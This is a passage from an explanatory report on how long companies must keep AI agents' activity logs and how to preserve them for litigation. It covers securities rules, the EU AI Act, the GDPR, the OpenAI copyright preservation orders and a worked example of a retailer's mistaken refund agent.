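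Until January 2023, a broker-dealer that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage, which prevents any change or deletion until a set date. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes the alternative that firms may now choose, a system that allows changes but keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must record every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual made it. It must also contain enough information to recreate the original record.

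If a brokerage's agent corrects an order from 100 shares to 1,000, write-once storage keeps the old record and adds a new one. An audit-trail system changes the record to 1,000 and keeps the old figure in the trail. The audit trail lets a firm use its ordinary business software, but the firm must trust that nobody with administrator rights can switch the trail off. The rule's term "the individual" also fits agents badly, so a careful firm would record both the agent and the person responsible for it.

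WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail must cover the finished daily record of trades, but not each update that staff make during the day. By the same logic, an agent's lookups and discarded plans would fall outside the audit trail unless they count as records in their own right. The system must also check automatically that its stored records are complete. This check helps guard against the silent losses that Shaw found after database crashes, but it can't detect an action that never reached the system.

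The rule also requires an executive officer or an outside party to promise the SEC access to the electronic records, and a cloud company that stores them must file its own promise. The SEC accepts a less demanding promise from the cloud company if the broker-dealer can reach the records without the company's help, but not if the broker-dealer must first ask the company to decrypt them. A firm that stores its agent logs with a software vendor should therefore hold the decryption keys itself.

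### Is an agent's activity a record?

Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications relating to their "business as such", a phrase from the 1930s that the SEC has never clearly defined. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (July 2026) reported that neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, had said whether AI prompts or their outputs qualify. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (August 2026) reported that a panel assembled by a technology vendor had reached the same conclusion.

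In June, the securities lawyers Diamond and Sheridan gave arguments for and against keeping prompts and responses as communications in *AI Prompts and Responses*. A prompt resembles a spreadsheet command or a database search, which nobody keeps as a communication. The phrase "business as such" may also exclude work only loosely connected with trading, such as drafting a compliance policy. On the other hand, an exchange with a model looks like correspondence, and it may be the only evidence of how a firm reached a decision. FINRA already treats messages that a chatbot sends to the public as the firm's own communications. In February 2026, a federal court in Illinois also rejected a brokerage firm's argument that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague.

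These arguments mostly concern prompts that employees type. An agent's log contains several kinds of material, and the uncertainty affects some more than others.

| Part of a brokerage agent's log | Must the firm keep it? |
|---|---|
| An order to buy 100 shares | Yes, because firms must record every customer order |
| An e-mail to the customer about the order | Almost certainly, as a business communication |
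| An employee's instruction to the agent | Unsettled |
| A database lookup or a message to another agent | Unsettled, though the case is stronger if it is evidence of a compliance check |
| The reasoning trace | Unsettled |

The duties are therefore clear for records of an agent's external actions but unsettled for most of the records that would explain those actions. This matters because an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace, as FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warned in January 2026.

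FINRA has offered advice on agents without making new rules. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used, and deciding how to track agents' actions. The next edition came out on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the new edition suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A brokerage that followed the last suggestion would have no equivalent of the retailer's refund agent.

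*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo et al., 2026) reports that most financial institutions are accepting more legal risk than usual because their lawyers don't want to obstruct AI. Some keep exchanges with an AI office assistant for longer than normal in case a regulator asks for them, but in ordinary storage rather than the write-once archive. This precaution costs little, but a firm would struggle to prove that nobody had altered the files.

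The SEC may narrow the recordkeeping duty before applying it to agents. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the agency had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such".

### Fines for messages that firms did not keep

Regulators have enforced Rule 17a-4 heavily against the many financial firms whose employees discussed business by text message or WhatsApp on personal phones, because the firms kept no copies of these "off-channel" messages. JPMorgan was the first to pay, agreeing to $200 million in late 2021, according to American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more*. The SEC has counted 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022, according to a statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results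 for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That averages about $24 million per action. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion, including penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Firms also had to admit their failures and hire outside consultants to review their procedures.

Failing to keep the messages was itself the violation, so regulators did not have to prove that any of them concealed a fraud. This made the rule fairly easy to enforce but also exposed it to criticism. The SEC's present leadership complains that these cases "identified no direct investor harm". The lack of identified harm is weak evidence that none occurred, since nobody can read messages that a firm failed to keep. The fines also don't show that retention protected investors.

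The securities industry wants a more lenient standard. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers*, a letter from SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, asks the SEC to specify the communications that firms must keep and to protect firms that follow reasonable procedures. It also asks the SEC to stop requiring cloud companies to file promises.

Firms that reported themselves paid much less, and some paid only 10% of what comparable firms did, according to Alston & Bird (2024). The discount worked partly because firms had good reason to think that investigators would reach them anyway. Companies that admit weak financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley seem to gain no such advantage.

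An employee who handles client business through a personal AI agent creates much the same problem as one who uses WhatsApp. Diamond and Sheridan think large fines for lost AI prompts are unlikely under the current administration. However, firms must keep a December 2026 communication until December 2029. By then, a new president will have taken office and may have appointed a stricter SEC.

### At least six months under the EU AI Act

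Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies exact contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record when the system was in use, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

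Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require a system's provider and its deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so a company that builds its own hiring agent on someone else's model may be both provider and deployer.

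These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second.

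Six months is short for several of the uses on the list. A rejected job applicant may take longer than that to learn that the same agent turned down other people from the same background. The Act's phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" could require a longer period, but the Act doesn't say how to choose one. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. After the logs are deleted, an investigator could still find out in detail how the system was designed, but might have no record of how it treated a particular applicant.

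### Deleting data from a log that must not change

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no maximum retention period. Under Article 5, companies must collect no more personal data than they need and may keep data that identify people only for as long as their purpose requires. Customers can ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs them for legal claims, but the mere possibility of a future lawsuit does not justify keeping all customer data indefinitely. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR can apply to a US retailer that sells to customers in the EU.

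The logging software can reduce the conflict by redacting names before it writes an entry. It replaces each name with a customer number and keeps the list that matches numbers to names elsewhere. A program can still check the payee rule by comparing the number on the return with the number on the payment. The numbers remain personal data as long as the retailer can link them to names.

Redacting an old entry is harder, because any change to it breaks the hash chain. Separate encryption keys avoid this:

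1. The software encrypts the full text of each refund with its own key and puts the encrypted text in the restricted store.
2. It adds a hash of the encrypted text to the chain.
3. When the retention period ends, the retailer destroys the key.

Once the key is deleted, nobody can read the text, even in backup copies or write-once storage. The encrypted text and its hash stay where they are, so the chain still passes verification. At 260,000 refunds a year and 32 bytes per key, a year's keys take only about eight megabytes.

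Hashing the encrypted text also prevents both auditors and snoopers from testing guesses about the payee once the retailer has destroyed the key. If the hash were of the original request, they could keep testing guesses after the deletion.

Key destruction creates a new way to hide misconduct, because an employee who wants to conceal a refund can destroy one key early instead of altering the log. The retailer should require two people to approve any early destruction and should record the destruction in the chain. It also has to delete every copy of an expired key. The law is not entirely settled on whether destroying a key counts as erasing the data. CNIL, the French data protection authority, wrote favourably in 2018 about similar methods for blockchains, but described them as close to erasure rather than equivalent to it.

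The retailer can also use tiered retention, which sets different periods for different parts of the log. It might delete the customer's messages after a year or two but keep the amount, the order number and the rule version for longer. This fits the GDPR well because the retailer can give a specific reason for each period.

### What model providers delete

A deployer can't count on the model's provider to keep a spare copy. Through most of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally deleted the inputs and outputs of business customers who used their models through an API within about 30 days. They kept some material longer, such as content they had flagged as possible misuse or that a customer had asked them to store. Providers often revise these terms, so a company has to check its own contract. Under a 30-day limit, the provider would have deleted its copy of the refund conversation about seven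 months before the lawsuit.

Some customers negotiate zero retention, under which the provider doesn't store text after processing a request, with exceptions for legal duties and sometimes for misuse. The agreement may not cover features that depend on stored files or conversations. Zero retention leaves less data to steal, but it also removes an independent record. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the provider's copies could confirm what the model had actually written. A deployer with a zero-retention contract needs another independent record, such as one kept by a separate logger between its own software and the model. The provider could also return a signed hash of each exchange, so that the deployer could later prove its copy was genuine without the provider keeping any text.

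### Storage for a million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and each log entry takes 20 kilobytes, or roughly 3,000 words of plain text.

| Period | Storage |
|---|---|
| One day | 20 gigabytes |
| One year | 7.3 terabytes |
| Seven years | 51 terabytes |

Storing the full seven years costs about $1,000 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte a month. The retailer's log is much smaller. If each refund takes five entries of this size, seven years of refunds take about 180 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

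The total grows quickly if each entry contains everything the model read. At every step, the software typically sends the model its instructions, the tool descriptions and all the earlier messages and results again. If the fixed part takes b kilobytes and each step adds a kilobytes, a log of the full context for a task of n steps takes

nb + an(n + 1)/2

kilobytes. With b = 40, a = 20 and n = 50, that is 27,500 kilobytes, compared with 1,000 for a log that records only what each step added. A million actions a day would then need about 1,400 terabytes over seven years and cost about $28,000 a month.

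Most of this is repeated text. The software can store each piece of text once and put only its hash in later entries, which brings the total back down to roughly 51 terabytes and still lets an investigator rebuild exactly what the model read at any step. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning about the cost of full logging is therefore more convincing for searching and monitoring the logs than for keeping them. Agents that work from screenshots are an exception, since one image can take more space than dozens of text entries.

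### Which rule would have kept the refund log

No retention rule clearly required the retailer to keep the record it needed.

| Rule | Does it cover the refund log? | Would it have lasted eight months? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and the SEC's seven-year rule | Only the auditor's papers, if the auditor happened to test this refund | Yes, but probably not for this refund |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | No, the retailer is not a broker-dealer | No |
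| EU AI Act | Almost certainly not, since paying refunds is not on the high-risk list | No, the minimum is six months |
| US tax rules | The amount and date, as support for the accounts | Yes, generally three years |
| Card industry's security standard (PCI DSS) | Possibly, if the agent's system handles card data | Yes, 12 months |

The card industry's standard comes closest. It binds companies through their contracts with banks and payment companies, and it requires them to keep logs of access to card data for at least 12 months. But these logs record only who used which system, when, and whether the attempt succeeded. Like the poor entry "refund agent, refund issued, success", they would not show that the agent had found two similar names and picked the wrong one. Many retailers also leave card data entirely to a payment company, so the standard may not cover the agent's log.

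### Matching the period to the harm

Most of these rules base the retention period on the type of company or record. A better starting point for agents is how long people take to discover that an agent has harmed them. The retailer can measure this from its own complaints by comparing the date of each wrong refund with the date the customer reported it. The figures below are invented.

| Log deleted after | Complaints received by then | Complaints per 1,000 that arrive too late |
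|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 200 |
| 6 months | 90% | 100 |
| 12 months | 97% | 30 |
| 24 months | 99% | 10 |

Keeping logs for 12 months instead of six would let the retailer explain 70 more cases in every 1,000. Extending the period to 24 months would add only another 20, which the retailer can weigh against the risk of holding an extra year of customers' messages.

Complaint dates miss customers who never notice the error, so the retailer should add cases that its own audits find. Late complaints may also matter more than their number suggests. A single class action can concern thousands of old refunds, and in most US states a buyer has four years to sue over a contract for the sale of goods. The retailer could therefore keep different parts of its log for different periods:

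| Part of the log | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages, search results, reasoning trace | 2 years | Nearly all complaints arrive by then |
| Order, customer numbers, amount, number of matches, rule and model versions | 4 years | Usual deadline for a lawsuit |
| Prompts, rules and their owners' names | 4 years after last use | Needed to interpret every entry made under them |
| Hashes and checkpoints | As long as the entries they protect | Needed to show that nobody altered them |

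Other kinds of agents need different retention periods. A flaw in software that an agent wrote may stay hidden for years, so the retention period for that agent's log should start when the company stops using the code, not when the agent wrote it. If an agent screens job applicants, the company should keep its log long enough to detect a pattern of discrimination that no single rejection would reveal.

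A new agent has no history of complaints, so the retailer could at first keep the agent's full log for four years, if it can justify this for customers whom the GDPR protects. It could shorten the period once it knows how late complaints arrive.

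## Litigation holds on agent logs

Once the retailer has reason to expect a lawsuit over the refund, it has to identify the relevant records, stop every process that would delete them, and keep them until the dispute is over, even if its retention schedule would allow it to delete them sooner. Lawyers developed this routine for employees' files and e-mail. They could ask employees what files existed and tell them not to throw any away, but neither step works with an agent.

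### When the duty begins

In the best-known case on litigation holds, Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued the bank UBS for discrimination. She said the proof was in her colleagues' e-mails, but several of the backup tapes that contained them had gone missing. Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, ruled that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation.

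Zubulake filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator in August 2001 and sued the following February. Scheindlin dated the duty to preserve evidence from April 2001, because almost everyone who worked with Zubulake already expected a suit by then. Colleagues had started labelling e-mails about her as privileged legal communications, even though no lawyer received them. Her supervisor testified that a suit was "in the back of my head". The duty would not generally have bound the whole firm if only one or two employees had expected a suit.

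The Federal Rules keep this test. Grimm (2015) explains that the amended Rule 37(e) creates no duty to preserve electronic records and leaves the judge-made duty in place. The committee that drafted the amendment noted that many kinds of event can alert a company to a possible suit, though some provide only "limited information". The article *Rule 37(e)* points out that the committee's note leaves the judge in each case to decide what effect other retention duties have, such as those for brokerage firms.

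Scheindlin's ruling depended on what Zubulake's colleagues were thinking, but if an AI support agent handles a complaint from start to finish, a customer's threat to sue may never reach an employee. The duty to preserve records also covers what a company should have known, so the company would struggle to argue that it was unaware of a message in its own system. Courts have not settled how to treat a threat that only software has read. The simplest precaution is a program outside the model that forwards to a person any message mentioning a lawyer, a court or a regulator.

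A pattern of complaints can matter more than any single threat. One customer missing $450 rarely leads to a federal lawsuit, but 40 customers whose refunds went to people with similar names might. Staff in a complaints department would probably notice the resemblance, but an agent that closes each complaint separately may not, so someone has to count similar complaints.

### What to keep

A company must keep one copy of anything unique and relevant that might help its opponent, including relevant documents it creates after the duty begins. It does not have to keep "every shred of paper", which Scheindlin thought would cripple large corporations. She focused mainly on the "key players", the employees likely to have relevant information. Backup tapes that a company keeps only for disaster recovery are generally exempt, unless they contain key players' documents that exist nowhere else.

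Proportionality also limits the hold. The committee's note asks for reasonable steps, not perfection, and lets judges take a company's resources into account.

The refund agent has no mailbox, and its records are spread across several systems, so it is easier to start from the disputed payment and list everything that could explain it.

| Record | What it could show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries for Customer A's refund | What the agent did | Retailer |
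| Log entries for other refunds | Whether other customers lost money in the same way | Retailer |
| Prompt, refund rule and tool settings on that day | Whether the retailer caused the mistake | Retailer |
| The agent's stored notes | What it carried over from earlier tasks | Retailer or a software vendor |
| E-mails of the rule's owner and the prompt's author | Who knew about the fault, and when | Retailer |
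| Copies of the model's inputs and outputs | Whether the retailer's log is accurate | Model provider |
| Payment records | Where the money went | Payment company |

The entries for all 175,000 refunds in the eight months before the suit take up only 17.5 gigabytes, so the retailer can keep them. A company with thousands of agents faces higher costs, mostly for searching the logs and removing personal data. If it wants to keep only a sample, it should agree on a sampling method with the other side before deleting the rest.

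### Whom to tell

UBS's lawyers told employees to keep their e-mails, but some deleted them anyway. Mondaq's *What we have here is a failure to communicate…* describes Judge Scheindlin's later ruling that lawyers must do more than issue the instruction and take "affirmative steps" to see that the client follows it. The duty to preserve evidence still rests on the client. In practice, lawyers interview the custodians, the employees who control relevant files, about what they keep and where.

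An agent cannot serve as a custodian, because its answers about where it keeps its notes may be wrong. Telling it to stop deleting things means adding a line to its prompt, which alters the system in dispute, and the agent may not follow the instruction reliably. The lawyers instead have to interview the engineers who run the agent, the log's administrator, the owner of the refund rule and whoever manages vendor contracts.

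### Stopping deletion

In August 2001, UBS told its employees to keep documents, but its outside lawyers did not tell the technical staff to stop reusing backup tapes until August 2002. A delay like this is more dangerous with agents, because software creates and deletes most of the evidence. A notice to staff does not stop a system from deleting old log entries every night. Someone has to change the deletion setting on that system and on each vendor's system.

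An agent can also destroy evidence during ordinary work. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software often replaces earlier messages with a summary. Some agents also keep a file of notes, such as "customers often confuse orders 1107 and 1170", and rewrite it between tasks. Unless the software saves the old text elsewhere, each summary or revision erases it. A hold should therefore require that the software save every version.

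Scheindlin suggested that one way to start a hold is to copy the whole computer system as it stood when the duty to preserve evidence began. For the refund agent, the copy should include the notes, the prompt, the tool settings and the order database. The retailer should also revoke any permission the agent has to delete files or close accounts, because the agent might remove relevant records while cleaning up files.

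If the retailer deletes old entries by destroying their encryption keys, the hold must also cover the keys, because the entries can't be read without them.

### The order to keep every ChatGPT log

The largest dispute over AI logs so far involves a model's maker, OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations joined later. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the central question as whether chatbots built from millions of news articles compete unfairly with the publishers. ChatGPT's output logs matter because they could show how often it reproduced the articles.

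In January 2025, the news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI keep these logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete, and whether it had a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not".

By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve its output logs without a court order, and the news organisations had filed figures suggesting that the volume of deleted data was significant. On May 13, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

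OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order would make it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. It also argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing to the tens of billions it had kept, and that preserving them was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

Wang declined to reconsider the order on May 16. Wang doubted OpenAI's assumption that the deleted conversations resembled the others, since a user might find a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hear about the lawsuit and then ask OpenAI to delete the evidence. Wang left proportionality open for a hearing on May 27. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang stressed at the hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data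 would not become public.

OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

Wang's concern applies to any sample from a log that has already lost entries. If a share d of the records is gone, the true rate of some event is

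p = (1 − d) × p_k + d × p_d

where p_k is the rate among the kept records and p_d the rate among the deleted ones. Suppose the retailer deletes the records of customers who close their accounts, and 5% have done so. If 10% of those customers' refunds went astray but only 0.5% of everyone else's, the true rate is 0.975%. Even a very large sample of the remaining records would show 0.5%, about half the true figure.

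The order also affected companies outside the lawsuit. OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that the order covered the data of businesses using its models through the API, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. A deployer that had promised to delete its own customers' data within 30 days could no longer be sure of keeping that promise.

### How the order ended

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties had negotiated. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving new logs from accounts connected with about 90 web domains listed by the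 news organisations, most of them apparently news sites.

The agreement ended the special order but expressly left OpenAI's duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged. A company in this position can't delete relevant evidence just because a court has lifted a broader order.

Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* treats the agreement as a model for getting out of an open-ended hold. A company can offer to keep the data of specific groups, exclude some countries and set an end date. Companies do best if they can document the hold's cost and its effect on privacy, because judges may narrow a broad order once they have the facts.

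A company that imposes a hold on itself also needs to end it deliberately. When the retailer's case is over, including any appeal, a lawyer should check that no other dispute covers the same entries and release the hold in writing. Ordinary deletion can then resume. If nobody releases the hold, the retailer will keep storing customers' messages for years without a good reason, which is a problem under the GDPR.

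### The sample of 20 million conversations

Preserving logs does not entitle the other side to read them, and the parties spent much of 2025 arguing separately about access. The news organisations, which file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say they first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million because of the engineering work each additional record would take, and the news organisations accepted this as a first step.

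OpenAI then declined to hand over the full sample, offering instead to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal court had ever ordered. By OpenAI's account, the news organisations conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample (200 to 1,200 conversations) might support their allegation of verbatim copying.

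Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had relied on: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identities, and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. Stein also rejected the argument that the court should have chosen OpenAI's less burdensome search.

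As OpenAI fairly pointed out, nearly all these conversations had nothing to do with the Times. But a set containing only the matching conversations would not have shown how rare matches were, and the news organisations would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find them.

OpenAI's first version, delivered in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions. Wang called the data "unusable", and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

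The March order also shows why a company needs someone who understands its logs. When an opponent wants to question a company, the company must choose and prepare a witness to speak for it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes Wang's finding that OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared". OpenAI had to make Monaco available a second time. A retailer questioned about its refund agent would also have to prepare a person to speak for it, since the agent could not be the witness.

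In July 2026, News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it destroyed billions of consumer conversations and almost all its API logs, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also say deletions continued under the May order and forced OpenAI to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample. They accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it could not search its logs for their articles when it had already done so.

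These are one side's claims, and much of the testimony behind them is redacted in the public version of the brief. Compressing a log is also different from destroying it, since OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations from compressed storage. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the news organisations want an "end run around proving their case", and that OpenAI has spent millions of dollars providing evidence. The motion appears to be undecided. Wang and Stein have rejected privacy as a reason to delete the logs or withhold the sample, but they have not decided whether OpenAI destroyed evidence unlawfully.

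### Makers and users of models

A company that only uses a model is unlikely to face an order as broad as OpenAI's. Any user's conversation could be evidence in the copyright case because the outputs themselves allegedly infringe. The refund case requires only the records of one agent doing one job, so most of what the provider's other customers do is irrelevant. OpenAI also ran the systems that stored and deleted the logs, whereas a deployer may depend on several vendors to do this.

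Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, makes the same distinction but warns deployers that it offers them little protection. The Federal Rules don't treat data from an AI system differently from other electronic records. A company therefore has to keep relevant prompts and outputs once it anticipates a suit, even if its retention schedule doesn't classify them as records.

*Zubulake* is probably still the closest precedent for a deployer. The retailer's situation is much closer to that of UBS, which had ordinary business records and a routine that erased them, than to OpenAI's.

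### Logs that a vendor holds

A party has to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Possession and custody mean roughly that it has the documents, while control extends to documents that someone else has. All federal courts agree that a party controls documents it has a legal right to obtain. Some, including those in New York, also include documents it has the practical ability to obtain. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that wider test in 1999.

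Suppose the retailer's contract lets it export its conversations from the model provider for 30 days. During that time the retailer controls the provider's copy under either test, and a court could expect it to export the data as soon as the duty to preserve begins. If the contract gives no such right but the provider exports data whenever a customer asks, the retailer probably has control in New York but perhaps not in California. Neither test can be met after the provider deletes the copy.

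A provider may also believe that its customers control the data. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told them that logs from the enterprise version of ChatGPT were outside its possession, custody or control. If the retailer and the provider each assume that the other is keeping the records, nobody will keep them.

Using an agent makes it harder for a retailer to preserve evidence because one refund can involve a model provider, a company that hosts the agent's notes, a search tool and a payment company. Each holds part of the record and deletes it on its own schedule. A company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to keep evidence for the retailer until it receives a subpoena, unless a contract requires it. The retailer should therefore negotiate the right to export data and suspend deletion before it connects an agent to a vendor. It should also record each vendor's deletion period,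 because the shortest one determines how quickly the retailer has to act.

### Prompts, settings and retired models

A hold should cover the retailer's system prompt, refund rule, tool descriptions and agent settings. The usual danger is that someone overwrites them while making improvements. An engineer who learns about the wrong refund will naturally want to rewrite the prompt that day, and should do so to protect other customers, but must save the old version first.

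The model itself is harder to preserve. The retailer can record which version it used, but it normally has no copy of the model and no right to one. When the provider retires that version, the retailer can no longer run the agent as it was. A court is unlikely to blame the retailer for failing to keep something it never controlled, but the court might ask what the retailer did when it learned that the model would be retired.

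*Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001) gives some guidance. A driver blamed an airbag for injuries in a crash, but the car belonged to someone else, who disposed of it before General Motors could inspect it. The appeals court held that a party who can't preserve evidence because someone else owns it must still warn the other side that the evidence may be lost.

By analogy, the retailer should tell the customer's lawyers the retirement date and offer them a chance to propose tests. It could then run the stored order through the old model several hundred times and keep the results, because nobody can repeat these runs after the model is gone. The retailer could also ask the provider for longer access.

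Some retired models are preserved after customers lose access to them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, the numbers that determine their behaviour, for as long as the company exists. A court could perhaps order tests on such a model in a large enough case. A $450 refund would hardly justify the expense, but a class action over thousands of refunds might.

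### The English duty

English court rules specify more of what a hold requires. Practice Direction 57AD, which covers most cases in the Business and Property Courts, requires anyone who knows that they are or may become a party to a lawsuit to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents in their control. These steps include suspending deletion and notifying employees and former employees in writing. They must also take reasonable steps to stop third parties that hold documents on their behalf from deleting them. Later, they must confirm in writing that they have preserved the relevant documents.

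The duty to contact third parties suits agents well because it requires a deployer to approach its model provider and tool vendors at the start. The trigger may be narrower than in the US, since the English rule depends on what a party knows, while US courts also ask what it should have known. A threat that only a support agent had read could therefore matter less in England. A single customer's claim for £450 would normally go through the small claims process, where the rules on documents are much lighter.

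### The refund case by date

Suppose the retailer deletes its log entries after six months and its model provider deletes its copies after 30 days.

| Date | Event | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2026 | The agent sends $450 to Customer B | The retailer and the provider each have a record |
| April 2 | Customer A complains to the support agent | Probably no duty yet, but both records still exist |
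| April 9 | The provider deletes its copy | No independent record of the model's output remains |
| June 15 | Customer A writes that a lawyer is looking into several missing refunds | The duty has probably begun |
| August 12 | The retailer moves to a new model version | The old version remains available until October 12 |
| September 1 | The lawyer's letter threatens a class action | The duty has certainly begun |
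| September 10 | Six months have passed since the refund | Without a hold, the log entries disappear |
| October 12 | The provider retires the old model | Nobody can run further replays |
| November 10 | Customer A sues | A hold that starts now is two months too late |

If the retailer starts the hold on June 15, it keeps its own log and has almost four months to test the old model. Waiting for the lawyer's letter would leave it nine days to find the right setting. The lawyers would probably argue about the weeks in between and whether the June message should have reached an employee.

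The delay also deprives the other customers of evidence. At 5,000 refunds a week, the retailer deletes the records of about 700 refunds a day as they reach six months old. Between June 15 and September 1, it would delete the records of about 56,000 refunds, some of which may have gone to the wrong people.

The retailer could avoid most of this by freezing the record of a refund as soon as a customer disputes it. Holds on employees' mailboxes are expensive, so companies have good reason to wait until a suit is likely, but freezing the log entries for 1,000 disputed refunds would take only 100 megabytes of storage. If the software had frozen the record on April 2 and exported the provider's copy, it would have saved both long before any legal duty to preserve them began.

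### A hold inside the logging system

Some storage services, such as Amazon's S3, let a company put a legal hold on a stored file, which blocks deletion until an authorised person removes the hold, regardless of the file's retention period. An agent's log needs a similar control that also covers encryption keys, notes and settings.

The deletion program may remove an entry only if its retention period has ended and no active hold covers it. Each hold names the dispute, the lawyer responsible, the start date, the agents and systems it covers, and the date of the next review. It should describe the records by their properties, such as "all refunds by the refund agent since December 2025", so that it also covers new entries automatically.

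For the refund case, the system could work as follows:

1. A lawyer enters the hold, and the system immediately stops all deletion for the refund agent.
2. The system adds an entry to the hash chain showing when the hold began and what it covers.
3. It copies the current prompt, settings, notes and order database, and then saves every later version.
4. It exports whatever the model provider and other vendors still have, and repeats this often enough to stay ahead of their deletion dates.
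5. Staff narrow the hold once they know which records matter, and a second person approves the change.
6. At the end of the case, two people release the hold, and the system deletes anything past its retention period that no other hold covers.

Stopping all deletion first is safer than starting with a precise search, because the deletion program may run that night. If the program cannot read the list of holds, it should delete nothing, since deleting old entries a day late does little harm.

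The retailer should also test the hold. It can create a dummy refund with an expired date, place it under a hold and check the next morning that the text is still readable. A separate daily count of the entries under the hold would show whether any had vanished. If UBS had tested its instructions this way in August 2001, it might have found that its technical staff were still reusing the tapes.

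## What courts can do when agent logs are missing

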